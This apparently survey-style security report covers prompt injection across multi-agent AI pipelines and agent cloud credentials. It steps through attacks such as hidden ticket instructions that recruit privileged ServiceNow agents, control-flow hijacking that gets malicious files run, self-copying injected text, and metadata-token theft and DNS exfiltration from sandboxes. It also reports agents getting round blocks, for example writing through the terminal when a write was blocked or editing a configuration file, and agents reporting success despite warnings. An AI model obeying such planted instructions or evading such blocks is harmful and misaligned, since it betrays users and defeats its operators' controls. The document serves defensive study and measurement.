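Providers now use automated attackers on their commercial models as well. OpenAI's GPT-Red sends a prompt, observes the response and tries again. According to IT Brief UK, it compromised nearly every model OpenAI tested it on, up to GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the new model failed one-sixth as often as GPT-5.5 on a benchmark of direct injections. GPT-5.6 Sol also resisted 99.95% of GPT-Red's direct injections, but it had trained against the same attacker, and the PIPETTE results give reason to doubt that resistance to one attacker carries over fully to others.

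Scores also drop when tests more closely resemble an agent's work. The security company NeuralTrust notes that GPT-5.6 Sol scored a perfect 1.000 on known attacks through connectors, which link a model to outside services, but 0.910 on a harder test involving search and function calls. OpenAI's October 2026 results for GPT-6 Sol show a similar gap. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the model resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. The retailer's ticket is an indirect injection, so the lower figure applies. OpenAI reported in September that its larger model, GPT-6 Astra, was "significantly more robust to prompt injections than GPT-5.6 Sol".

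Anthropic has published attack success rates for different numbers of attempts in its system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. The table combines figures from the cards for models released between February and July 2026, as reported by VentureBeat, Digital Applied (2026) and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attack success rate | Reported by |
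|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, no added safeguards | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Same, no added safeguards | 200 | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Same, safeguards on | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 200 per scenario | 2.09% | Digital Applied |
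| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 200 per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | General test by the security firm Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Same | 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder |

The setting an agent works in can affect its resistance to injected instructions more than the choice of model does. Opus 4.6 withstood every attack in a coding environment, but when it operated a graphical interface, an attacker with 200 attempts usually succeeded. The safeguards prevented only about a quarter of those successes. A company that looks only at the coding result could badly underestimate the risk of using the model to click through websites.

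Browser agents have improved since then. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Attackers do not choose attacks at random, so the real uncertainty is greater.

According to VentureBeat, Google's model card for Gemini 3 gave no absolute success rates, which makes the model hard to compare with the others. The figures from Anthropic and OpenAI are already slightly out of date, because Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 and OpenAI published its GPT-6.2 system card eight days later.

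### What a small success rate means over many attempts

An attacker who fails can file another ticket. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.87% | 25% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
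| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

The first row uses GPT-6 Sol's failure rate on indirect injections. At that rate, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success by the 24th ticket. To keep the chance below 1% over 1,000 tickets, the retailer would need a model that fails no more than about once in 100,000 attempts. Because the risk accumulates, it also matters whether a published percentage counts single attempts or whole scenarios. A failure rate of 0.41% per attempt grows to a 56% chance of at least one failure over 200 attempts, whereas a figure of 0.41% of scenarios broken within 200 attempts already includes the repetition.

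Real attempts are rarely independent. Attacks on Opus 4.6 had a 17.8% chance of success per attempt, from which the formula predicts a 79% chance of success after eight attempts and near certainty long before 200. The measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, likely because scenarios differ in difficulty. In an extreme case, every attempt would succeed in a quarter of scenarios and no attempt would succeed in the rest. The average success rate would then stay at 25% however many attempts were made, though the formula would predict 94% after ten. Sending the same text repeatedly has a similar effect, because a model that ignored it once will probably ignore it again.

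Attempts can also depart from independence in ways that favour the attacker. Someone who learns from each failure has a better chance on the next attempt, so a rate measured on first attempts understates the danger. The defender can learn too, and if a detector flags the third suspicious ticket from an account, the retailer can close the account before the attacker makes a hundredth attempt. The formula is therefore a rough guide to how risk grows, and a direct measurement with a stated number of attempts is better where one exists.

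### Why use them anyway

The injections that Google found on the public web were mostly crude, which is the kind that trained models and detectors handle best. Most attackers do not make 200 carefully optimised attempts. A retailer can add a detector or spotlighting without rebuilding its pipeline, and it gets the provider's training against injection whenever it moves to a newer model. Defences that force an attacker to make many attempts also give the retailer more chances to notice the attack.

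Models have become better at ignoring injected instructions since 2023, although no single test covers the whole period. Bing Chat followed instructions planted in web pages in 2023, and the small 2024 model that Lan and colleagues tested did so in most runs. In Gray Swan's test, an attacker with 15 attempts at Opus 5 succeeded 2% of the time. The tasks and models differ too much for a precise comparison, but test design probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

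In-band defences can also make judgements that a fixed rule cannot. A rule in the database software can block an edit to another customer's account, but it cannot distinguish a confused customer's oddly worded ticket from a fraudster's, as a model often can. However, the model offers no guarantee, and OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. A 2% failure rate might be tolerable for an agent that only drafts replies for an employee to check, but not for a records agent that can edit every customer's address.

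## How an injection passes from one agent to another

In the parcel attack, the records agent changed the victim's address without seeing the ticket. The attacker could only send text to the triage agent, which cannot edit anything, but the request still reached the records agent, the only one with write access to the database.

Agents in a pipeline have to act on each other's messages to share work. But a message from the triage agent may contain words that a stranger wrote, and the orchestrator cannot reliably tell which ones. An agent that acts on the stranger's words becomes a confused deputy. This can happen even when no single agent does anything that looks wrong.

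### A tainted answer read as an instruction

Agents send each other content the user asked for. They also send status reports, error messages and progress notes, which the orchestrator uses to decide which agent to call next. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) attacked this second kind of message. They call the technique control-flow hijacking because it changes which agents run and in what order.

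In the simplest version, a user asks the system to open a file that an attacker has prepared. The file agent opens it and finds what looks like a permission error, with a notice that the file must be run as a program before anyone can view it. The agent reports this accurately to the orchestrator, which treats the attacker's demand as a status report from another agent. Since orchestrators are built to work around errors, this one directs a code-running agent to run the file, which gives the attacker control of the computer.

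Triedman and colleagues tested the attack on three open-source multi-agent frameworks, using four OpenAI and Google models from 2024. When the attack came from a web page, the systems ran the malicious code in 45% to 64% of attempts, depending on the orchestrator. A plain average of the paper's rates for each model gives a higher range, roughly 49% to 77%. Ordinary prompt injections from earlier studies worked at most 1% of the time. The models are now old, so the gap between the two attacks on the same systems matters more than the absolute rates.

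Refusals by individual agents did not reliably stop the attack, because a refusal protects the user only if the rest of the system learns of it and stops. In one run, a coding agent refused to write malicious code, so the file agent wrote some itself, with a comment warning against running it, and the code-running agent then ran it. In other runs, the coding agent added warnings to the code but reported success to the orchestrator, which ordered it to proceed.

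A security check on one agent can fail for a similar reason. Trail of Bits' *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS*, published in July 2025, reproduces the attack in demonstrations built with Google's Agent Development Kit. In one of them, a web-reading agent uses a model to screen the pages it fetches. The check doesn't cover the part of a page's address after the "#" sign, so the attacker puts the instruction there. Trail of Bits recommends putting checks in the software that coordinates all the agents, because malicious text can come from users and other agents as well as from the web. It doesn't report success rates, so the demonstrations show only that these attacks are possible.

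### Messages that look official

A message's format can also give it authority. In the role-confusion experiments, models judged who was speaking largely by style, even when a tag identified the real source. If an attacker gets the triage agent to format part of its summary like a notice from the retailer's developers, the orchestrator may treat that part as a real notice. It would then be a confused deputy, obeying the ticket's author as though the instructions came from the developers.

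Software can try to prevent this by labelling each message with its origin before the model reads it. Han (2026), in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, measured how much such labels matter when agents exchange tasks over A2A. The attacker controlled an agent with a valid credential, as a business partner's agent might have, and sent tasks meant to persuade the target agent to install a small program. Once running, the program took commands from the attacker and sent files back directly, so the target agent's only opportunity to stop the attack was before installation.

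Han tried three versions of the attack on three agent programs, each paired with five recent Chinese models, for 900 runs. The attack succeeded in 27% of them. In 50%, the model did not carry out the malicious part, and in 14% it started but stopped on its own. In the remaining 9%, the model complied but the agent software blocked the attack.

The agent program made a large difference. With the same models, the attack succeeded in 12% of runs on Hermes, 24% on OpenClaw and 45% on Claude Code. Claude Code was running other companies' models, so its figure does not measure Anthropic's models. Hermes warns the model that an A2A message comes from an untrusted peer. OpenClaw labels the message only as having arrived over A2A, and Claude Code, which has no built-in A2A support, adds no label.

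Han tested whether the warning explained the gap by replacing it with neutral wording in a setup where Hermes had resisted all 20 attacks. The attack then succeeded in 12 of 20 runs. In another test, Hermes already had a malicious tool installed, and calling it led to a successful attack in 19 of 20 runs. After Han added a similar warning to tool content, no attacks succeeded.

These results differ from those of Lan and colleagues, whose tags for untrusted pages had no effect. The difference may be because Han's labels warned explicitly of malicious content and the models were newer. But Han deliberately chose the setup in which the agent programs differed most, and did not rewrite the attacks to get around the labels. A warning label is still an in-band defence, so an adaptive attacker may be able to persuade the model to ignore it.

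Blocking actions in software had a different weakness. When Hermes blocked the model from writing to a protected location, the model often wrote there through the terminal instead. The model also got around a blocked command in OpenClaw by editing the configuration file directly. A block therefore works only if it covers every route to the same result. OpenClaw's did so with one model and one version of the attack, where the model complied with the attack in all 20 runs but the attack never succeeded.

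The overall rate of 27% is not an estimate of everyday risk, because Han designed the attacks to produce a range of outcomes, not to succeed as often as possible, and allowed any agent with a valid credential to send any task.

### A weak agent recruits a stronger one

An agent that lacks the permissions an attacker wants may be able to get help from one that has them. AppOmni, which sells security software for business applications, demonstrated this on Now Assist, the AI agents in ServiceNow's workplace platform. These agents can find and call on each other when they cannot finish a task alone.

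AppOmni's researcher Aaron Costello deployed two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents in a channel that only an administrator could use. One read and categorised support tickets, and the other could read, create and update records. The attack went as follows:

1. Costello created a user who could file tickets but not read other people's.
2. As that user, Costello filed a ticket with hidden intent: its description told any agent reading it to copy a confidential ticket's contents into this one, with help from other agents if necessary.
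3. The administrator asked the categorising agent to process the new ticket.
4. That agent could not do the copying, so the platform searched for one that could and passed the job to the record-management agent.
5. The record-management agent read the confidential ticket and copied its contents into the attacker's.
6. The low-privileged user opened their own ticket and read the stolen text.

ServiceNow's access rules did not allow this user to open the confidential ticket directly. But Now Assist agents normally run with the privileges of whoever starts the conversation, in this case the administrator. The record-management agent was the confused deputy, because it used an administrator's rights on behalf of a user who had almost none. In other tests, agents gave a malicious user the administrator role and emailed the contents of records to an outside address. ServiceNow's prompt injection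 protection was on during all of these tests.

ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation. The attack depended on settings that customers can change, but the ones that let agents find each other were on by default. The available models supported the feature, agents deployed in the same channel automatically joined one team, and each agent became discoverable when someone published it. An administrator could therefore connect a harmless agent to a powerful one without knowing it.

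AppOmni recommends that a person approve each use of a powerful tool, and that companies put agents with different duties in separate teams. The retailer could follow the second recommendation by hiding its records agent from the triage agent. That would not have prevented the parcel attack, though, because the orchestrator is supposed to call both agents.

### Reaching a chosen agent on Amazon Bedrock

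On ServiceNow, the platform chose which agent to recruit, whereas Unit 42's *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents* describes how an attacker could target a particular agent. The researchers attacked a sample application built with Amazon Bedrock Agents, Amazon's service for creating agents on hosted models. In the application, a supervisor coordinated three other agents, which handled energy forecasts, solar panel advice and peak demand reduction. The attacker was a legitimate user typing into the application's chatbot, so the injection was direct, but the instructions had to pass through the supervisor or a router to reach the target agent.

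The attack had four stages:

1. The researchers worked out how the application delegated requests. Bedrock can send everything through the supervisor, or it can use a lightweight router that passes simple requests straight to another agent. They sent a message that produced a different reply in each mode.
2. They discovered the other agents. The supervisor's instructions told it not to disclose them, but it was willing to describe in general terms what its colleagues could do.
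3. They delivered instructions to the agent they wanted. With a supervisor in charge, they asked it to pass on their text unchanged. With a router, they worded the request to match the target agent's speciality.
4. They exploited the agent. Two attacks extracted descriptions of an agent's instructions and tools. In a third, the solar panel agent created a fraudulent ticket requesting a refund and free credits.

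The solar panel agent was supposed to create tickets only for problems it could not resolve automatically. It created one for an invented complaint because the supervisor had relayed the request. The agent's log showed that the attacker's text had arrived intact.

Unit 42 found no vulnerability in Bedrock itself. The researchers ran the tests in their own accounts, with Amazon's Nova Premier model and the default prompts. They left off Bedrock's guardrails and its pre-processing step, which checks requests before the agents act on them. When they switched on the guardrail for prompt attacks, it stopped all of their attacks. The demonstration shows what developers risk by leaving that guardrail off, but not how it would perform against someone who rewrote the attacks to evade it, as researchers have done with other detectors.

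### Corrupting the plan

Many systems use one agent to plan a job, another to carry it out and a third to check the work. *PlanFlip* (Wang, 2026) argues that the planner is an especially valuable target because the other agents follow its decisions. The planner becomes a confused deputy when it uses its authority over the whole job to assign work that an outsider wants done.

Wang measures the reach of such an attack by comparing the attacked plan with the plan the agent would otherwise have written. If a plan has *n* steps, the cascade amplification factor is

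κ = (number of steps that differ) / *n*.

In a job with *n* steps, an attack on a single tool call affects one step, so κ is at most 1/*n*. An attack on the plan can change every step, so κ can reach 1. For a job with five steps, the limits are 20% and 100%.

The limit of 1/*n* assumes that a corrupted step does not affect later ones. In practice it often does, because agents pass their results on and may revise the plan in response. The measure also counts changed steps rather than harm, and in the parcel attack a single extra database edit achieved everything the attacker wanted.

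Wang tested nine models on four tasks, including planning a trip and preparing a financial report, in 3,479 runs. Each run used one model as Planner, Executor and Critic. The planted text looked like a retrieved document or a tool's output. Depending on the version, it replaced the goal, added a false prerequisite, supplied false facts, or gave the Planner a new role.

Using one model for every role may create what Wang calls a correlated-agent blind spot. If the Planner writes a corrupted plan, the Critic may approve it because the same model tends to accept the same content in both roles. The table shows Wang's figures for four of the nine models, averaged across tasks and attacks. Plan change ranges from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different).

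| Model | Critic flagged attacked plan | Critic flagged normal plan | Plan change, attacked | Plan change, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68% | 18% | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 2% | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 0% | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The first column counts how often the Critic noticed that something was wrong, but Wang treats it as the attack success rate and concludes that more capable models are more vulnerable, with GPT-5 the worst. The attacks changed GPT-5's plans about as much as GPT-4o's. The main difference was that GPT-5 usually noticed while GPT-4o almost never did, so the figures could just as well mean that GPT-5 is a better checker.

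The evidence for the blind spot is stronger, though still mixed. Wang had two other judges, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B, rate how well the plans served the user's goal. Normal plans scored 1.00. Attacked plans that the Critic had approved scored 0.80 when GPT-4o was the attacked model and 0.68 when Llama-3.3-70B was, so they had drifted from the user's goal but still served much of it. Llama-3.3-70B was both a judge and an attacked model, which weakens the claim that both judges were independent.

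A second test asked models to criticise their own plans. GPT-4o caught at most 10% of each type of attack. Llama-3.3-70B caught none according to the paper's text, but between 30% and 100% according to the paper's results table. A checker that uses the same model as the planner can therefore still catch attacks in some cases, and the wording of the request to check may matter too.

Wang proposes having a different model write its own plan for the same goal, then raising an alarm if the two plans differ by more than 0.4. This flagged 43% to 89% of attacked GPT-4o plans, depending on the attack, and 80% to 100% of Llama-3.3-70B's. It also flagged every attacked DeepSeek-R1 plan, even though the attacks had supposedly changed none of them. Two models can plan the same trip differently, so the method may raise many false alarms. Using a different model as the checker is still a reasonable precaution,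 but these results do not show how well it works.

### Text that copies itself

In the attacks described so far, the attacker's request had to survive each agent's rewording, and a triage agent might drop it by accident when shortening its summary. An attacker can reduce this risk by telling each agent to include the planted text in its own output. The Morris II worm used this method to spread between email assistants. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) was later the first paper to show text copying itself from agent to agent within one application.

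The planted text in their attack has four parts: an instruction to abandon the original task, a new task suited to the agent's role, a running note of what earlier agents have found, and an instruction to repeat the whole text in the agent's answer. In one example, a web-reading agent picks up the text and passes it on. A database agent then adds private records to the note, and a coding agent writes a program that sends the note to the attacker. Each agent is a confused deputy with a different power. Together they supply what data theft requires, which is private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out, though no single agent has all three.

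Lee and Tiwari describe the effect as a recursive collapse. Normally, each agent applies its own function to the previous agent's output, as in *f*₃(*f*₂(*f*₁(*x*))) for a chain of three. After infection, every agent applies the same function, set by the planted text.

The tests used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo and compared the attack with a version that did not copy itself. Copying mattered most when each agent could see only part of the conversation, because the version without copying had trouble getting past the second agent, while the self-copying version continued down the chain. The self-copying version's success rate was still about 20% lower than when all agents shared the full history, so limiting what agents could see reduced the attack's success but did not stop it. With a shared history, copying was less important because later agents could read the original text anyway. It even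 made data theft slightly less successful in longer chains, perhaps because each agent also had to copy the prompt correctly.

GPT-4o, the more capable model, was better than GPT-3.5 Turbo at recognising the attack but was infected more often, and once infected, it carried out the attack more effectively. GPT-3.5 Turbo often copied the injected text incompletely or did nothing useful with it.

The researchers also simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs, with one agent infected at the start. On average, the infection reached all 10 agents in the smallest town by turn 4.7 and all 20 in the next by turn 6.3. If each agent talks to one other agent per turn, the number infected can at most double each turn, so infecting 10 agents takes at least four turns. The infection in the smallest town therefore spread almost as fast as possible.

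The spread depended on how the agents' memory worked. A model rated the importance of each memory from 1 to 10, and agents retrieved only the three memories that ranked highest on importance, relevance and recency combined. GPT-4o gave the planted text an average rating of 1.94, and the infection died out within a few turns. When the text included a request for the highest rating, GPT-4o gave it a 10 every time, and the infection spread through the town.

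Labeling each message with the sending agent's name reduced attack success by only 5% on its own. Combining the label with a special character inserted between words stopped every attack tested, and combining it with an instruction to leave the user's request unchanged reduced success to 3%. Lee and Tiwari wrote their attacks by hand and acknowledge that automatically generated ones could do better.

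Malicious text does not always spread. Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, gave one agent in a group chat a secret and tried to make it reveal the secret. The agent did so in one case, and the other two agents did not repeat it. The researchers made only a few attempts with a small, older model, and their text contained no instruction to copy it. Still, the result illustrates that an injection needs some way to get from one agent to the next.

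An injection can keep working through a loop between agents, without any self-copying text. In a demonstration by Trail of Bits, a web page leads the code-running agent to create a second page, which the web-reading agent then visits. The second page plants a false user preference in the web-reading agent's memory. From then on, even without the original page, the web-reading agent sends any code it finds online to the code-running agent, which runs it.

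### When the agents belong to different companies

The retailer can inspect all of its own agents, but not a delivery company's agent that it calls over A2A. In *A2ABreak*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) looked for attacks that remain possible even when everyone follows the protocol's rules and recommendations and turns on every optional safeguard.

They used language models to turn the A2A specification into a formal map of 37 states and 76 transitions between them, then searched the map for paths that break the protocol's own security goals. Manual review confirmed 11 vulnerabilities and rejected about a quarter of the candidates. Three of the vulnerabilities bear directly on how an injection travels:

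- A2A groups related tasks under a context identifier, but the specification does not tie that identifier to its owner. Another authenticated client can therefore add a task to someone else's context, where it may influence later work.
- Each agent authenticates only to the next one in the chain. If the delivery company's agent passes a job to a mapping company's agent, the mapping agent cannot verify that the retailer requested it. A malicious agent in the middle can collect credentials meant for others.
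- Agents describe their own skills, and the protocol provides no way to verify them. A rogue agent can advertise a skill that it lacks and receive confidential data along with the task.

When a requester's identity is lost along a chain of agents, confused deputies are hard to avoid, because an agent cannot check the authority of a requester it cannot identify. These gaps are in the specification, and individual products may add their own checks. Lotfi and colleagues reported the two most severe gaps to the project's maintainers and are working with them on fixes.

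Attackers can also use self-written descriptions to get their agents chosen. Qiao and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini Pro select an agent for 106 flight-booking requests. When two agents had descriptions of similar length, the models chose the more positively worded one about 98% of the time, and they still did so 84% of the time when the descriptions were closer in tone. An attacker might therefore enter a pipeline with a flattering description and no prompt injection.

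If something goes wrong, the companies may struggle to find out where it began. *Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) points out that each company keeps its own logs, and privacy rules may prevent them from sharing everything. Models also blend their inputs, which makes tracing harder. Ordinary software can label a piece of data and follow it through each operation, but a model's answer does not show which input led to which sentence. The delivery company may see only that the retailer's agent sent a strange request, while the ticket that caused it is in the retailer's records.

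### Fourteen routes through one pipeline

Most of these studies examine one or two routes. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, compared 14 routes in one system that analysed financial documents. Its six agents were an orchestrator and one each for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. Paul and Nandy wrote 50 malicious texts, or payloads, for each route and counted an attempt as successful if the target agent did something outside its permitted role. The agents' system prompts already included an instruction to reject unauthorised requests.

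| Category | Routes and success rates | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injection by a user | Overriding instructions, 22%; imitating a system message, 18%; changing the task midway, 16% | 19% |
| Indirect injection through tools | Poisoned documents, 48%; poisoned responses from outside services, 44%; poisoned tool descriptions, 42%; instructions in altered output fields, 38% | 43% |
| Injection between agents | Tainted answers, 36%; imitating system format, 34%; long messages that crowd out instructions, 28%; delegation outside the permitted chain, 26% | 31% |
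| Manipulation of the orchestrator | Sending tasks to the wrong agent, 32%; corrupting combined results, 28%; preventing a job from ending, 24% | 28% |

Attacks through outside data succeeded most often, and four of the six agents were vulnerable to at least one attack. Attacks through messages between agents succeeded less often, but more often than a user's direct commands. An outside attacker may need to succeed twice, first to take over one agent and then to influence another through it. If the table's rates apply to each step and the steps are independent, a poisoned document followed by a tainted answer would work about 17% of the time (0.48 × 0.36).

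Paul and Nandy then tested four defences. Message signing attaches a cryptographic signature and a record of origin to every message between agents. Boundary checks examine each message's format and length and use a classifier to look for instructions. Limited tool access gives each agent only the tools it needs for its role. Anomaly detection looks for unusual communication patterns, such as a message to an unexpected agent.

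| Defence | Direct | Through tools | Between agents | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Message signing | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Boundary checks | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Limited tool access | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Anomaly detection | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

No single defence worked well in every category. Signing nearly eliminated injection between agents but did nothing about poisoned documents, while boundary checks did the reverse. Limiting tool access did not change how often one agent misled another, but in these tests it prevented agents from using tools outside their roles. Together, the defences added 225 milliseconds to a job that took 4.8 seconds. The classifier flagged 2.3% of harmless content.

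The result for signing is surprising because a signature can prove which agent sent a message, but a hijacked agent would sign its tainted answer like any other. The record of origin may have helped the receiving agent reject such messages, but the paper does not separate its effect from the signature's.

Paul and Nandy state that all four defences together reduced the overall success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%, but the second number does not match their category figures. Every route had the same number of payloads, so the overall rate should be the average across the 14 routes, which is (3 × 3.8 + 4 × 4.6 + 4 × 1.2 + 3 × 3.4) / 14, or 3.2%. The same calculation for system prompts alone gives 31.2%, which matches the stated figure.

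The choice of models and payloads matters more than this discrepancy. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all from 2024, and reported the highest rate among the three for each route. The table therefore combines the worst results from different models, and a system running any one of them might do better. The researchers also refined their payloads to get past the system prompts but kept them fixed when testing the four defences. An attacker who knew about the boundary checks could look for wording that the classifier misses, so the rate against a determined attacker could be well above 3.2%.

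## What a hijacked agent can reach in its cloud account

In the parcel attack, the attacker could use only the tools that the retailer's agents already had. But an attacker who obtains an agent's cloud credentials can do anything its service account is allowed to do, even if the developer never built a tool for it. The account's permissions depend partly on the platform's default settings, and researchers found in 2025 and 2026 that some of these defaults granted very broad access.

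### How a running agent gets its authority

Programs in the cloud often have no stored password. When the retailer deploys its records agent on a managed platform, the platform attaches a service account to the machine that runs it. Amazon Web Services (AWS) calls its equivalent an execution role. When the agent's code needs to read a file, it requests a token from the metadata service, an internal web address that supplies short-lived credentials. The code sends the token with its request, and the storage service checks what the account may do. Google Cloud's *Choose the best way to use and authenticate service accounts* describes software libraries that detect an attached service account automatically, so a developer may never handle a token.

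The metadata service does not check which part of a program is requesting credentials. AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* warns that "any code or actor running inside the VM" (virtual machine) can obtain them.

On Google's cloud, two settings limit what someone can do with a token. Permissions determine what the token's account may do with particular resources, such as reading the files in one storage bucket. OAuth scopes determine which services will accept the token. A request succeeds only if both allow it. For example, if the records agent's account may read a bucket but its token has no storage scope, a request to read the bucket fails.

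A developer who does not choose a service account may get one without noticing. Google creates and manages accounts called service agents for its own services to use. Google Cloud notes that its console shows them on the permissions page only if the user ticks a box.

### A malicious agent on Vertex AI

In March 2026, Unit 42's *Double Agents* examined Agent Engine, the part of Google's Vertex AI platform that runs customers' agents. The researchers wrote and deployed a malicious agent themselves, so the study assumes an attacker already controls the agent's code. A company could give an attacker that control by installing a ready-made agent from a stranger.

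Whenever someone called the agent, one of its tools queried the metadata service and returned the reply. The reply contained a token for the default service agent, along with the project's name and the token's scopes. With this token, the researchers could list every storage bucket in the customer's project and read every file. If the retailer kept database backups in the same project, a triage agent deployed this way could have read them, although its job is to summarise tickets.

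The token also worked in projects that belong to Google. The researchers used it to download container images from private repositories that ordinary user accounts could not open. These images are the software packages from which the platform starts its machines. The researchers also found images they had not known about. In another Google-managed project, set up to run their agent, they found a build file that named internal storage buckets. They tried to open one of them, but the token lacked permission.

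The researchers did not reach any Gmail, Calendar or Drive data. The token's scopes covered these Google Workspace services, and customers could not narrow them, but by default the service agent had no permission to read Workspace data. If an administrator had later granted that permission, an attacker with the token could have read the data. Google confirmed that the service agent could not alter production images, so an attacker could not have used it to plant code in the software that other customers run.

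Unit 42 reports read access to particular repositories and buckets, so SecurityWeek's *Google Addresses Vertex Security Issues After Researchers Weaponize AI Agents* overstates the result when it describes "unrestricted access" to the Google project that hosts Vertex AI. The researchers also raised, but did not test, the possibility of a lasting backdoor, because the platform stored the agent's code in pickle, a Python file format that can run hidden code when a program loads it.

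### What an injection would need

Someone who can only file a ticket cannot add a tool to the retailer's agent, so they could steal the agent's token only if it already had a tool that can reach the metadata service. A tool that runs code could reach it, and so could a tool that fetches web pages, if it accepts internal addresses as well as public ones. Security researchers call the weakness in the web-fetching tool server-side request forgery.

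The model would also have to follow the planted instruction, and the attacker would need a way to use the returned token. The agent might include the token in an answer or a web request, as in the leaks described earlier, or injected code might use it immediately. A triage agent that can only fetch and summarise tickets cannot reach the metadata service. But a pipeline with a code-running agent might be able to, since Triedman and colleagues showed that a hijacked orchestrator can send such an agent a malicious file to run.

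The Vertex AI study did not measure how often a model would obey such an instruction, so it gives no success rate for the whole attack. Elastic, a security firm, has a detection rule called *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Runtime Prompt Targeting Credentials or Instance Metadata* that searches agents' logs for prompts of this kind. Elastic cautions that the rule can also flag legitimate discussions of the metadata service.

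### Two routes for insiders

Two months before the Unit 42 study, the security company XM Cyber published *Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026), which showed how someone with few permissions in a Google Cloud project could obtain a service agent's token.

Shparaga and Hasson's first route required permission to update an existing agent on Agent Engine. They hid code in a currency conversion tool, and the next time a question triggered the tool, the code gave them remote control of the agent's machine. They did not need access to the project's storage, because the update could load its files from a public bucket in any account. From the machine, they requested the service agent's token, which let them read chat sessions, agents' memories and storage buckets. The token also allowed every operation on memories, so an attacker could probably plant instructions that return in later sessions,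 as SpAIware did in ChatGPT, though they did not report trying this.

The second route went through Ray on Vertex AI, a service that spreads large computing jobs over several machines. A user with the read-only "Viewer" role could click a link in Google's console and get full administrator control of the main machine. The service agent attached to that machine had overly broad permissions, including one to obtain tokens for other service accounts, which could have opened up much more of the project. The scopes of the service agent's own token blocked this, but they still allowed reading and writing in storage and in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. In Unit 42's study, the scopes were too broad and missing permissions limited access.

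Both routes start from an account inside the company, such as a dishonest employee's or one whose password was stolen. An outsider could start the first route by submitting a ticket, but only if the ticket reached an agent allowed to update other agents.

Google told Shparaga and Hasson that the services were "working as intended" and forwarded their report to its product team. After Unit 42's report, Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts Vertex AI uses and changed the deployment process the researchers had exploited. It also advised customers to replace the default service agent with their own service account, with only the permissions the agent needs. The retailer could give its triage agent an account that can only read tickets and call the model. An attacker might still steal the token but could not use it to open the backups.

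### Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

Researchers found similar problems on AgentCore, Amazon's platform for running agents. Its Code Interpreter tool lets an agent run code in a small virtual machine, which was supposed to have no outside network connection in "sandbox" mode. Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised* reported in 2025 that code in the sandbox could still get the credentials of its execution role. An attacker who got those credentials out could use them from another computer, even to access services that the sandbox could not reach.

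Unit 42 found a way to get data out of the sandbox. AWS had described the sandbox as offering "complete isolation with no external access", but code inside it could still look up domain names, and a lookup reaches a server run by the domain's owner. The researchers put a test secret at the start of a domain name they controlled, looked the name up from the sandbox, and read the secret in their server's log. The server's replies could also carry commands into the sandbox.

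Unit 42 also found that AgentCore's metadata service answered simple web requests without a session token. Amazon's newer metadata services require one, and the caller must obtain it with a type of request that a page-fetching tool usually cannot send. An agent with a tool that fetched any address it received could therefore have exposed its credentials without running any code. This is the most direct route from a planted instruction to cloud credentials in these studies, but Unit 42 demonstrated the weakness by running its own code, not through an injection.

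Requiring a session token does not stop code inside the machine from obtaining credentials, because the code can request a token too. In *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation*, BeyondTrust obtained credentials this way from four types of AgentCore environment. For two of them, the attacker needed only one permission, which lets its holder run commands as administrator on the agent's machine. These commands do not pass through the model, so guardrails on prompts cannot stop them. BeyondTrust recommends creating code interpreters and browsers without an execution role when they do not need AWS services, so that there are no credentials to steal.

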